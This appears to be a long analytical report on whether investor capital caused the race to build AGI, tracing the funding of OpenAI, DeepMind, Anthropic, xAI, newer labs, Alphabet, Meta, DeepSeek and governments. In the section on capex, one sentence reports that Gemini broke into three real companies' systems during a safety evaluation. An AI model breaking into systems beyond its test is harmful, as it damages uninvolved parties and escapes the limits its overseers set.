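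OpenAI's plans grew anyway in 2017, when its researchers were building an AI to play the video game Dota and discovered that they would need far more computing power than they had imagined, according to a timeline published by OpenAI. In June, Musk asked for the cheapest way to make sure that computing power was "not a constraint". In July, Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, wrote that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially every year, but that AGI might be possible with less than $10 billion of hardware. Ten billion dollars was roughly seventy times what all the donors gave, and nobody had offered OpenAI anything close to it. The founders had therefore set their goal and estimated its cost before they knew who would pay.

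They then discussed turning OpenAI into a company that could sell shares. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* says that Musk agreed to this in 2017 and that the talks ended when the others refused to give him full control. They also rejected a merger with Tesla, his car company. In an email to Musk and Altman, published by The Tech Emails Files, Sutskever acknowledged Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create "an AGI dictatorship". He wrote that the others shared this fear, then argued that it was also a reason not to give Musk control. Sutskever was risking the support of OpenAI's largest donor, so his email is better evidence of sincere fear than Altman's 2015 pitch.

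The founders were thinking about money too. In a private journal from 2017, Greg Brockman, another founder, asked himself what would get him to $1 billion. Musk's lawyers quoted passages from the journal in court filings, and OpenAI replied that they had picked snippets out of context. Even allowing for that objection, the journal suggests that the hope of a fortune can influence a founder's plans before investors offer any money.

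### The loss of a donor and the first billion

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* reports that his exit left the non-profit unable to pay for training on supercomputers. OpenAI's costs were about to rise further, because it had decided to build on the transformer, a design from Google researchers whose performance kept improving with more data and computing power. That December, Musk wrote that OpenAI's chance of being relevant was 0% without a dramatic change in its resources, and that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately.

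In March 2019, OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to OpenAI's non-profit. Semafor quotes OpenAI as saying it wanted to raise more capital "while still serving our mission". In June, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, told its chief executive in an email that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training AI models. The email became public years later in an antitrust case against Google. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, a month after Scott's email. Rivalry between large companies therefore helped to supply the capital, as the financing view would predict.

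Musk's departure is close to a natural experiment, because OpenAI lost its main donor largely through a quarrel over control. Musk also doubted that OpenAI could catch up, so the experiment isn't a clean one. When the money stopped, OpenAI didn't lower its ambitions, but changed its legal form and found another backer within about eighteen months. Its ambition didn't depend on any one source of funds. But the founders believed they needed billions from somebody, and they gave up part of OpenAI's original structure to get them.

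There is less evidence that the money made OpenAI safer. OpenAI's 2018 charter warned of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". According to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, Sutskever's team had fewer resources to study the risks of advanced AI after ChatGPT's success turned OpenAI towards products. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI was by then the best-funded AI start-up in the world. This counts against a simple version of the cushion view, though the chips may have gone to paying customers rather than to anything investors asked for.

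### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. The trial took place in Oakland in April and May 2026. After three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, a jury of nine found that Musk had sued too late (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

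The verdict therefore leaves open whether OpenAI gave up its mission for money. The cut-off dates for Musk's three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), and the jurors found that any harm to him had happened before those dates. So any commercial turn he was complaining about had begun before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Musk said he would appeal.

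The exhibits are more useful than the verdict, although each side's lawyers chose the ones that helped their case. They also show how Musk's account changed. In 2018 he told OpenAI's founders to raise billions a year, but when he later saw that investors valued the company at $20 billion, he texted Altman that it was "a bait and switch".

Altman evidently believed that the supply of money limited the number of OpenAI's rivals. In October 2022, he wrote to OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a free model about as capable as GPT-3 before the start-up Stability AI or somebody else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded", according to the text posted by Willison (2026). He was writing privately to his own directors and had little reason to pretend. While raising $6.6 billion in 2024, OpenAI reportedly asked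 investors not to back five competitors, including Anthropic and xAI, which fits Altman's earlier belief.

### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general intelligence, when few researchers or investors took that goal seriously. They found a few unusual backers, including Peter Thiel's venture fund, Elon Musk, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worried about the dangers of AI. In January 2014, Google bought the company for a reported £400 million. Hassabis later said that Google's resources let him concentrate on research instead of raising money.

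At DeepMind, the ambition clearly came first. Scarce capital ended the company's independence, but its work continued and probably sped up. Google covered its large losses for years and in 2019 wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. This is close to what the financing view predicts for a world without AGI investors, in which start-ups disappear and a large company continues their research.

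But the sale also created new rivalry. Musk had tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind, and fear of what Google might do with it became the main argument for founding OpenAI. If DeepMind had raised enough venture capital in 2014 to stay independent, Altman's email might have been less persuasive, and OpenAI conceivably might not have been founded in 2015.

### Anthropic

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic a few months later. Tallinn led their first round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. In April 2022, they raised $580 million, most of it from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX and his associates. Many of these early backers cared about AI safety, so they were probably more patient than ordinary venture investors.

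Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but held it back from the public. In March 2023, after ChatGPT had come out, Anthropic said it had begun releasing Claude because the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. This delay, by a lab with plenty of money from patient investors, is some of the best evidence for the cushion view in these histories. However, the delay ended when rivals narrowed the gap, while the lab still had money.

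FTX collapsed in November 2022 for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's research. Anthropic had already received FTX's investment, but it could no longer expect more money from its largest backer. Google invested about $300 million around the same time, and Amazon promised up to $4 billion in September 2023. As with OpenAI, losing one funder doesn't seem to have changed the lab's plan, but both labs were looking for new funders when other investors were eager.

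Anthropic's plans grew as more capital became available. In a fundraising document obtained by TechCrunch in April 2023, the company described a model ten times as capable as the best then available, which would cost $1 billion over 18 months. It predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. A month earlier, Anthropic had said publicly that it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. The two statements aren't strictly contradictory, but each suited its readers, and the prediction of an unbeatable lead would appeal to investors who want to own the winner.

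The same contrast appeared in June 2026. 杨 reports in *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因* that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told a conference that training AI was extremely capital-intensive and well suited to financing by public markets. That day, the company published an essay arguing that the world should have the option to slow down or pause. Amodei also said that Anthropic didn't want to buy more computing power than it could use effectively. If that is true, its plans still set some limit on its spending.

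By early 2026, Anthropic had closed 15 funding rounds in four years, or about one every three months, according to S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026). When rounds are this frequent, it is nearly impossible to tell whether a given plan came before or after the money, so process tracing works best on a lab's first years.

### xAI

Musk registered xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He already had a grievance against OpenAI and a long-standing fear of Google, and he was rich enough to start without outside investors. By December, xAI had raised about $135 million. It raised another $6 billion in May 2024 and built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 advanced chips, a job the company said took 122 days. S&P Global describes a later round of $20 billion. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, took over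 xAI in early 2026.

xAI would almost certainly have existed without AGI investors, although Musk's own wealth consisted mostly of shares that other investors had bid up. But it might not have grown as large. Musk wrote in 2018 that a serious competitor to Google needed billions of dollars a year, and xAI spent that much only after outsiders invested.

### Billions before a product

The founders of the older labs put their ambition on record years before anyone invested a billion dollars. More recent founders have raised that much almost immediately. The table shows the time from each lab's launch to its first deal worth at least $1 billion.

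| Lab | Launch | First deal of $1 billion or more | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2015 | Microsoft, July 2019 | 43 months |
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | Amazon, September 2023 | 32 months |
| xAI | March 2023 | Several investors, May 2024 | 14 months |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Several investors, September 2024 | 3 months |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | Several investors, July 2025 | 5 months |
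| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | Several investors, December 2026 | 4 months |

The last three labs are what journalists call neolabs, research companies that prominent scientists start after leaving large AI companies. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by The Economist of 29 such labs founded in two years. Together they had raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35% of them had released a commercial product. Most of these labs could not have started on anything like their present scale without investors, so they are the best evidence that capital adds competitors.

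Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI. It promised to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human experts in nearly every field, and said this would keep its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". This business plan follows the cushion view. JNS reports that investors valued the company at $30 billion in 2025, when it had about 20 employees. In July 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, took a large stake. SSI said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*), so by its own account capital made it faster.

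It is less clear whether the insulation has lasted. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (August 2026) reported that investors were pressing for a product and that a first model might be days away. Singh's article, from October, still mentions only the lab's goal and its funding, which The Economist put at $8 billion. If Globes is right, even very patient investors became restless within two years.

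Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's technology chief, launched Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 and raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. Investors were largely betting on the reputations of Murati and the researchers who had joined her, according to Cadena 3's *Accel busca liderar una ronda de financiamiento de $1.000 millones*. The company now offers Tinker, a service for adapting existing models to customers' needs, and in July 2026 it released a model called Inkling. Cadena 3 puts its revenue at more than $100 million a year.

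Money did not keep the Thinking Machines team together. Стаценко (2026) reports in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that several co-founders returned to OpenAI and that a third of the staff had left by November, some of them for Meta. Rivals were offering much higher pay. The company was nevertheless close to raising another $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation, according to *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026).

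Nvidia was to provide about half of that round, according to *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026). Its $5 billion investment in SSI made up more than half of that lab's total funding. Unlike other investors, Nvidia gains from the number of labs as well as from the success of any one of them, because every new lab is another customer for chips and a start-up is less likely than Google to design its own. Nvidia therefore has reason to fund as many labs as it can, whereas investors who want a single winner have some reason to avoid funding its rivals.

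The new labs may still add less to the race than their number suggests. Together, the 29 labs raised about half of what OpenAI is on course to burn in 2026. Many are also trying approaches other than scaling up today's models. Ámbito's *Neolabs* reports that Flapping Airplanes, which raised $1 billion without a product on sale, is looking for ways to train AI with less data and computing power, and that AMI Labs, started by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, is trying to build systems that understand the physical world. Such a lab could bring AGI closer if its idea works, but until then it puts little pressure on Anthropic to hurry.

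Discovery Loop may be different because, if it succeeds in automating AI research, it could matter to the larger labs long before it matches their spending. Jeff Dean, previously Google's chief scientist, leads the company, which develops AI for hard problems in machine learning, science and engineering. EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) reports that the company has 43 founding staff and claims to have run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops since August.

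### Plans that failed for want of money

Defenders of the financing view can reply that investors picked Sutskever, Murati and Dean for what they had already done, and that such people would have pursued AGI anyway. The histories mostly support this. Ambitious founders who couldn't raise enough money offer a way to test how much it matters.

In 2026, S&P Global revisited 14 start-ups that had led the field in early 2024. Three of the ten best funded had gone bankrupt, lost most of their staff or seen a larger company hire their team. Most of the others had raised no money since or had changed strategy after realizing they couldn't keep up with the leading model developers. Nine of the 14 had stalled, as measured by valuation growth.

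Adept was founded in 2022 to build general intelligence that could operate software. In June 2024, it announced that its original plan would have required a lot of attention to raising money for its own large models. It dropped that part of the plan, and Amazon hired its chief executive and much of the team. Inflection AI, which Suleyman co-founded after leaving DeepMind, raised about $1.5 billion, but he left for Microsoft in March 2024 with most of the staff.

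Ambition alone was therefore not enough to keep a lab in the race. But lack of money wasn't necessarily the root cause, because investors may have lost interest in these companies after their models fell behind. The cases also fit part of the financing view, since Suleyman and Adept's founders went on building AI for richer employers, as did the people leaving Thinking Machines. When a start-up fails, its employees mostly move to other labs, so the failure reduces the number of labs more than the amount of talent working on AGI.

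Investors also influence the industry by choosing which founders to fund. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important* points out that companies that don't seek profit may receive no investment or never get started, even if investors control no decisions at the companies they fund. If investors fund only people who promise to build AGI quickly, the industry speeds up without anyone changing their mind. SSI complicates this argument, because investors gave billions to a lab that promised not to sell anything for years. They seem to have selected for talent and ambition and been flexible about profit. There is no comparable record of investors giving billions to a founder who promised to stay behind the frontier.

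### Who chose to race, who could pay, and how many entered

In each of the four older labs, the founders chose their goal before large investors arrived, and they said their main reason was fear of who else might get there first. OpenAI's 2017 emails are the strongest evidence, because the founders were willing to lose their biggest donor over it. These histories favor the view that investment financed the race rather than caused it. The case for that view is weaker at the newest labs, whose founders could count on billions in investment when they left their jobs.

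Only labs with enough capital could act on such goals. The cost of computing power was part of the reason DeepMind sold itself, OpenAI gave up its purely charitable form, and Adept abandoned its plan. It is harder to tell how much investors affected the speed of the labs that survived. SSI's tenfold expansion and xAI's growth after 2024 are the clearest signs that more money made labs move faster, but both labs had reason to exaggerate what they would do with the money.

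The argument that investment causes racing is strongest when applied to the number of labs. Without outside investors, Anthropic and SSI would probably not exist as separate companies, and OpenAI might have ended up inside Tesla or Microsoft. Many of their researchers would have worked at Google, where Sutskever and Amodei had worked. Fewer independent labs would have competed for the same people and chips, and Google would have had less reason to fear that one of them would get ahead.

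## Companies and governments that race without AGI investors

If AGI-premised investment were the main cause of racing, developers that don't need it should race less. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta have paid for AI mostly from advertising profits. The Chinese lab DeepSeek ran for about three years on money from a hedge fund. Governments can fund AI development with taxes.

### Alphabet and Meta

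Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin control Alphabet, through shares with extra votes. Stuart Russell's claim that investors would throw out a chief executive who slowed down therefore can't apply to Zuckerberg, and at Alphabet investors would need the founders' consent. Yet both companies have increased their capital expenditure about as fast as anyone could build data centres.

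| Capex, $ billion | 2024 | 2025, forecast that October | 2026, latest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 52.5 | 91–93 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 39.2 | 70–72 | 135–145 |

The 2025 forecasts come from Quartz and insider.gr's *Meta*, and the 2026 forecasts come from CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* and Meta (2026). Alphabet and Meta both expect to keep investing heavily in 2027.

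Alphabet's and Meta's capex now exceeds the cash their businesses generate, which makes their free cash flow negative. CNA reports that Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time in the company's 22 years on the stock market, and reached −$9.1 billion in the third. Meta's was −$2.1 billion in the third quarter, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier (Meta, 2025).

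Both companies have turned to outside capital. Alphabet sold $25 billion of bonds in November 2025 and more than $30 billion in February 2026, according to HuffPost Greece's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη προκαλεί επενδυτική τρέλα στις αγορές*. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025. In June 2026, Alphabet also began selling new shares. Mediafax's *Google pregătește una dintre cele mai mari finanțări din istoria sa* describes this as a major change for a company that had been one of Wall Street's biggest buyers of its own stock. The planned sale grew from $80 billion to $85 billion, the largest share offering ever, according to Dina's *Alphabet raises record $85B in equity for AI infrastructure* (2026). It included $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway.

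Alphabet's fundraising doesn't show that it now depends on AGI investors. Lenders receive fixed interest and gain nothing extra if Alphabet builds AGI. Buyers of its shares get part of a business that earned $26 billion in the third quarter, which justifies most of the price without AGI, although some were probably paying for AGI too. Alphabet also didn't need the money to cover the quarter's spending. According to figures in IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*, it raised $41.1 billion from notes and new shares, more than four times its cash shortfall, and ended with $265.1 billion in cash and securities. Without borrowing, selling shares or using savings that quarter, Alphabet would have had to cut its capex by about 18% and Meta by about 6%, even if neither had paid dividends.

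The main reason their leaders have given for the spending is the danger of falling behind. On an earnings call in July 2024, an analyst asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, whether the company might build too much computing capacity. He answered that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing", according to Fierce Network, because Google could use spare data centres for other things and because failing to be "at the front" would have a much more significant downside. Only the second reason depends on Google having rivals.

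Zuckerberg made a similar argument on the *Access* podcast in September 2025. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that Meta faced a greater risk if superintelligence arrived sooner than it had planned for, leaving it out of position for the most important technology in history. He was betting on the value of the technology, and no shareholder can overrule him.

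Brin's motive is clearer still. He was already one of the richest people in the world when he urged Google's AI staff, in early 2025, to work 60 hours a week. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites a news report of this request, in which he described those hours as necessary to win the race to AGI.

Ordinary shareholders have put pressure on companies both to limit AI spending and to keep up with rivals. Alphabet's shares fell 10% after it published its third-quarter results, partly because of weak advertising revenue and partly because of its cash burn. Microsoft's rose more than 5% the same day, helped by free cash flow that beat expectations. But CNA reports that investors also feared Alphabet might fall behind by spending too little. Hours before the results, Google announced a new model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to counter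 the perception that it had fallen behind, according to The Standard's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. Shareholders may therefore have influenced when Google announced the model, even though they don't control the company. Google initially limited Carbon to trusted cybersecurity specialists, so the timing of the announcement isn't evidence that it skipped a test.

Capex is also a poor measure of racing. Google's cloud business rents computing to other companies, and its revenue more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion a quarter. When Alphabet announced the share sale, it said that demand for its AI services exceeded supply (CNA's *Alphabet plans to raise $80 billion for AI goals*). A company with full data centres would build more even if it had no interest in AGI. The evidence on safety is thinner. Exame (2026) reports that during a safety evaluation in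 May 2026, Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies after a configuration error connected the test to the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic have had similar accidents, so Google's profits have not obviously made it more careful. But these accidents are too few to show that it is equally careless.

### DeepSeek and other Chinese labs

Liang Wenfeng made his money with High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that uses computers to pick trades. The fund bought thousands of Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export, and in 2023 Liang used its staff, chips and profits to start DeepSeek. He told Chinese journalists that venture capitalists wanted to cash out quickly, which didn't suit research, and that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

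With this backing, DeepSeek built the models V3 and R1, whose low cost set off a market shock in January 2025. DeepSeek said the computing for V3's final training run cost under $6 million, not counting earlier research. At the time, it said its goal was AGI even though it had no outside investors to persuade. DeepSeek is the clearest case of a lab near the frontier that AGI investors did not create or fund.

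DeepSeek gave up that independence in June 2026, when it raised more than $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion. Two months earlier, the valuation under discussion had been $10 billion. Liang, who had owned nearly 90% of the company, put in about $3 billion himself, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Most of the other investors had to invest through a partnership he manages. They got no votes and can't sell for five years, as The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* explains.

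Before the deal, Liang repeatedly told investors that he remained committed to AGI, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). He also ranked research above short-term profit. The founder set the goal and picked investors who would accept it, as the financing view predicts. But some investors, despite lacking votes, have already pressed DeepSeek to find more ways to charge users, Mint reports, and the company is expanding its work on AI agents that could bring in revenue.

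It is uncertain how much the money will speed up DeepSeek. In Outlook Business' *China's AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round*, an analyst in Beijing argues that DeepSeek has no reason to match its American rivals' computing budgets because it can't buy the best American chips. If so, an extra billion dollars speeds up DeepSeek less than it would its American rivals, and DeepSeek's modest spending isn't evidence of restraint. DeepSeek hopes to get more computing power from Chinese suppliers, and its V4 model, released in April 2026, already runs on Huawei chips.

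Unlike DeepSeek, the Chinese start-ups Zhipu and MiniMax have always depended on investors. Both relied on venture capital and technology companies, and Zhipu also had money from state-backed funds. They listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 while still making heavy losses, and each raised more than half a billion dollars. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, they need investors to believe in their future, though the two listings together raised only about 1% of the $122 billion that OpenAI secured in March. Alibaba is more like Google. In February 2025 it promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years, and its chief executive called AGI its primary goal. China therefore has the same mixture of funding as the United States, and DeepSeek was unusual by the standards of either country.

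### Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump began removing restraints on AI as soon as he returned to office in January 2025, when he revoked an order by Joe Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. His AI action plan that July stressed national leadership in AI. Exame reports that in September 2026, after the heads of the leading labs had called for a slowdown, he repeated that he would not slow AI development and said that the justice system should deal with any abuses.

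Trump's government took two steps in the other direction that month. After he met Xi Jinping, it announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI. Days later, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Neither step limits how fast a company may train its next model.

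China's government has pushed hardest on adoption. Its "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, set targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI by 2027 and 2030. Companies must register chatbots before offering them to the public, which can delay a release but not a training run. The government's national AI fund also invested about $150 million in DeepSeek, roughly 2% of the funding round, after considering whether to lead it. Unlike the other outside investors, the fund kept its voting rights.

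Beliefs about the advantage of being first can make governments race without any investors. Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated path to AGI. The first to build it gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c, which stands for dangers such as losing control of the technology. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. Each country will accelerate whatever the other does if

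(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating when its rival holds back. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second 40, the shared cost is 20 and x is 0.3. The gain is 0.2 × 60, or 12, which is less than 20, so both countries can safely hold back as long as each trusts the other to do so. If officials come to believe that coming first is worth 200, the gain rises to 32 and both accelerate, although each would be better off if neither did. This change in belief is enough to make them accelerate, even if the officials are wrong and the technology has not changed.

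Even in the calmer case, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, so Abraham and colleagues emphasise ways to verify what the other side is doing. An incident channel could help the two governments understand each other's fears, but it wouldn't let either check the other's training runs.

Under this formula, investors can still matter indirectly. When markets value a lab at close to a trillion dollars, officials may take this as evidence that AGI is near and very valuable, and raise their estimate of A. The formula also suggests why the two governments might behave differently. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States concentrates on building frontier models, while China may concentrate on deploying them widely. A government that expects to gain nearly as much from using AGI as from inventing it has a small A − B and less reason to hurry. However,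 the model assumes that governments direct their companies, and the White House has mostly let the companies set the direction.

### How OpenAI sped up Google

All these comparisons share a serious weakness, because developers react to each other. A company or government without AGI investors shows what would happen without AGI investment only if it isn't affected by the investment others receive. Google received no money from OpenAI's investors, but what those investors funded changed Google's behaviour.

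By 2021, Google had a chatbot called LaMDA, which it kept from the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At a staff meeting soon afterwards, Google's leaders defended their slower approach, saying that a mistake would do more damage to Google's reputation than to a start-up's. But managers had also declared a "code red", and Page and Brin returned to help plan a response. In February 2023, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of OpenAI's biggest backer, Microsoft, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Google. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, and then merged its two main AI research groups.

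The years before ChatGPT are the best guide to what a profit-funded lab does when no well-funded start-up is challenging it. Google did a lot of ambitious research, including inventing the transformer, but was slow to release products based on it. Google treated ChatGPT as an emergency, but it changed its releases before it changed its spending. Alphabet's capex rose only from about $31 billion to $32 billion in 2023, then jumped in 2024.

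Such spillovers can hide the effect of capital. Suppose OpenAI and Google would each develop AI at a speed of 10 without AGI investors. Investors' money raises OpenAI's speed to 20, and Google, afraid of being left behind, speeds up to 18. Investors have then added 10 to OpenAI's speed and 8 to Google's, but anyone comparing the two companies would see a difference of only 2 and conclude that investors hardly matter. The more strongly rivals react to each other, the more this comparison understates the investors' effect.

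Money also flows between the groups. In October 2025, Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic's investors therefore indirectly pay for part of Alphabet's capital spending on Google's data centres.

DeepSeek isn't a clean comparison either. Liang founded it months after ChatGPT showed what large language models could do, and its researchers could study what American labs had published. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of using outputs from OpenAI's models to train its own. If so, OpenAI's investors unwillingly funded some of DeepSeek's progress.

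Companies without AGI investors can also spur AGI investment, as when fear of Google helped to create and fund OpenAI. In 2017, two years before Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI, China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and noted that other major countries had made AI a national strategy. So investors didn't start the rivalry, but they funded ChatGPT, which made it urgent.

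### China as an excuse

Geopolitical rivalry may explain less of the racing than company leaders claim, because it is a convenient argument for them. Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which a photographer captured, included the reply that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. He was defending a social network at the time. In March 2025, while fighting several copyright lawsuits, OpenAI told the White House that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked while American companies could not rely on fair use of copyrighted works. In October 2026, Meta cited "fierce competition both domestic and international" when it announced new non-voting shares, which will let it raise capital while Zuckerberg keeps control.

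Each of these statements supported something the company wanted anyway. But Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership in September 2025, at an estimated cost of hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, which suggests its leaders believe at least some of what they say about China. The decision also served Anthropic's commercial interests by making it harder for Chinese rivals to learn from its models.

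The American government hasn't always acted as if everything depended on beating China either. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds. An administration convinced that the first country to build AGI would win everything would be unlikely to let its rival buy the chips to build it. This makes the financing view's claim that governments would replace private investors harder to accept. They might, but they would need enormous sums. OpenAI and Anthropic raised $187 billion between them in two rounds in the first half of 2026, more than a thousand times what China's AI fund gave DeepSeek.

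### If AGI investors left now

Because of spillovers, comparing Google with OpenAI can't isolate the effect of AGI investors. The comparison is more useful for predicting what would happen if those investors withdrew today. Alphabet's operations generated $174 billion in cash in the year before its share sale, according to Mediafax, which is more than three times its 2024 capex. Zuckerberg has the votes to keep spending for as long as Meta's advertising business lasts. Both companies already have the chips, the researchers and leaders who think falling behind would be worse than wasting money. They would lose some cloud customers, but they could still train frontier models.

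It is much less certain that they would keep up their present speed. With OpenAI and Anthropic gone or greatly reduced, Google might return to the caution it showed with LaMDA, or it might focus on competing with Meta and the Chinese labs. Brin's call for 60-hour weeks and Zuckerberg's fear of being out of position suggest that continued competition is more likely, at least while they believe AGI is close. But both men formed those views in a race that investor-funded start-ups had already sped up. Google had the money to build a public chatbot long before 2022 but released one only under pressure from a competitor.

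## How investors and labs reacted to shocks and pauses in 2025 and 2026

Because Google and OpenAI respond to each other, comparing them reveals little about how investors' money affects either. Another approach is to compare how investors and labs behaved just before and just after sudden news, which economists call an event study. They estimate how far a share would have moved without the news, given what the whole market did, and attribute the rest of the movement to the news. On 14 September 2026, for example, Nvidia fell 3.4% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.48%. If Nvidia's shares normally move about twice as far as the index, they would have fallen about 1% anyway, and the other 2.4 percentage points are attributed to the news.

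The method works only if the news surprised people and nothing else important happened that day. It also understates the effect of news that moves the entire market, because subtracting the market's movement removes part of the effect. Labs' conduct is harder to study this way than share prices, because companies revise spending and release plans over months, and a lot else happens in that time.

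### DeepSeek's cheap model

DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step, on 20 January 2025. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many tests, and DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run of its base model cost under $6 million. If a lab could come that close for so little money, the sums planned for chips and data centres looked excessive. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January, and the company lost almost $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 3.1%, while Apple and Meta rose.

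R1 had been public for a week when the crash came, and the cost figure for a month. Nvidia's shares were higher on the Friday before the crash than before R1's release, helped by the announcement of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Investors seem to have reacted to the attention R1 received over the weekend, when DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart. An event study of the days around the release would have missed the crash.

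The companies that buy most of Nvidia's chips did not cut their spending plans. The table compares their first forecasts of 2025 capital expenditure with their October forecasts.

| Company | First forecast for 2025, $ billion | Date | October forecast, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 60–65 | 24 January | 70–72 |
| Alphabet | 75 | 4 February | 91–93 |
| Amazon | about 100 | 6 February | about 125 |

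Meta offers the clearest before-and-after comparison because it published its spending forecast three days before the crash, repeated it two days after, and raised it in April. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that it was too early to know what DeepSeek meant for spending, but that he still expected heavy investment to be an advantage. Microsoft gave up some data-centre leases, according to analysts at the bank TD Cowen, but kept its plan to spend about $80 billion that financial year. At the end of March, SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, led an agreement to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI at a valuation of $300 billion, nearly double its valuation the previous October.

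The crash therefore shows that labs responded to evidence that a good model could be cheap by spending more, but not what they do when capital is scarce. We would expect more spending in a race, because a cheaper method helps every competitor and each has to use the savings to get further. But ordinary business could produce the same result. Microsoft's Satya Nadella cited the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently makes it cheaper and so increases total use.

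Sam Altman's reaction is better evidence of racing. On the day of the crash, he called R1 impressive and said that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". The pressure to hurry came from DeepSeek, which then had no outside investors, and this fits the financing view better than the driver view. It is unclear how much OpenAI brought forward. Four days later it released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, but Altman had already promised it for around then.

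### The September call to slow down

Dario Amodei published his call to pace AI development on Saturday 12 September 2026. Altman endorsed it, and on the same day *Fortune* published his statement that OpenAI would not go public that year. The table shows how stocks moved on Monday, using figures from NDTV Profit's *SoftBank Share Price Tanks 13%, Kioxia Falls 10%*, The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026) and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

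| Share or index | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|
| SoftBank | −13.2% at its lowest |
| SK Hynix (memory chips) | about −5.4% |
| Samsung Electronics | about −4% |
| PHLX index of chip companies | −5.9% |
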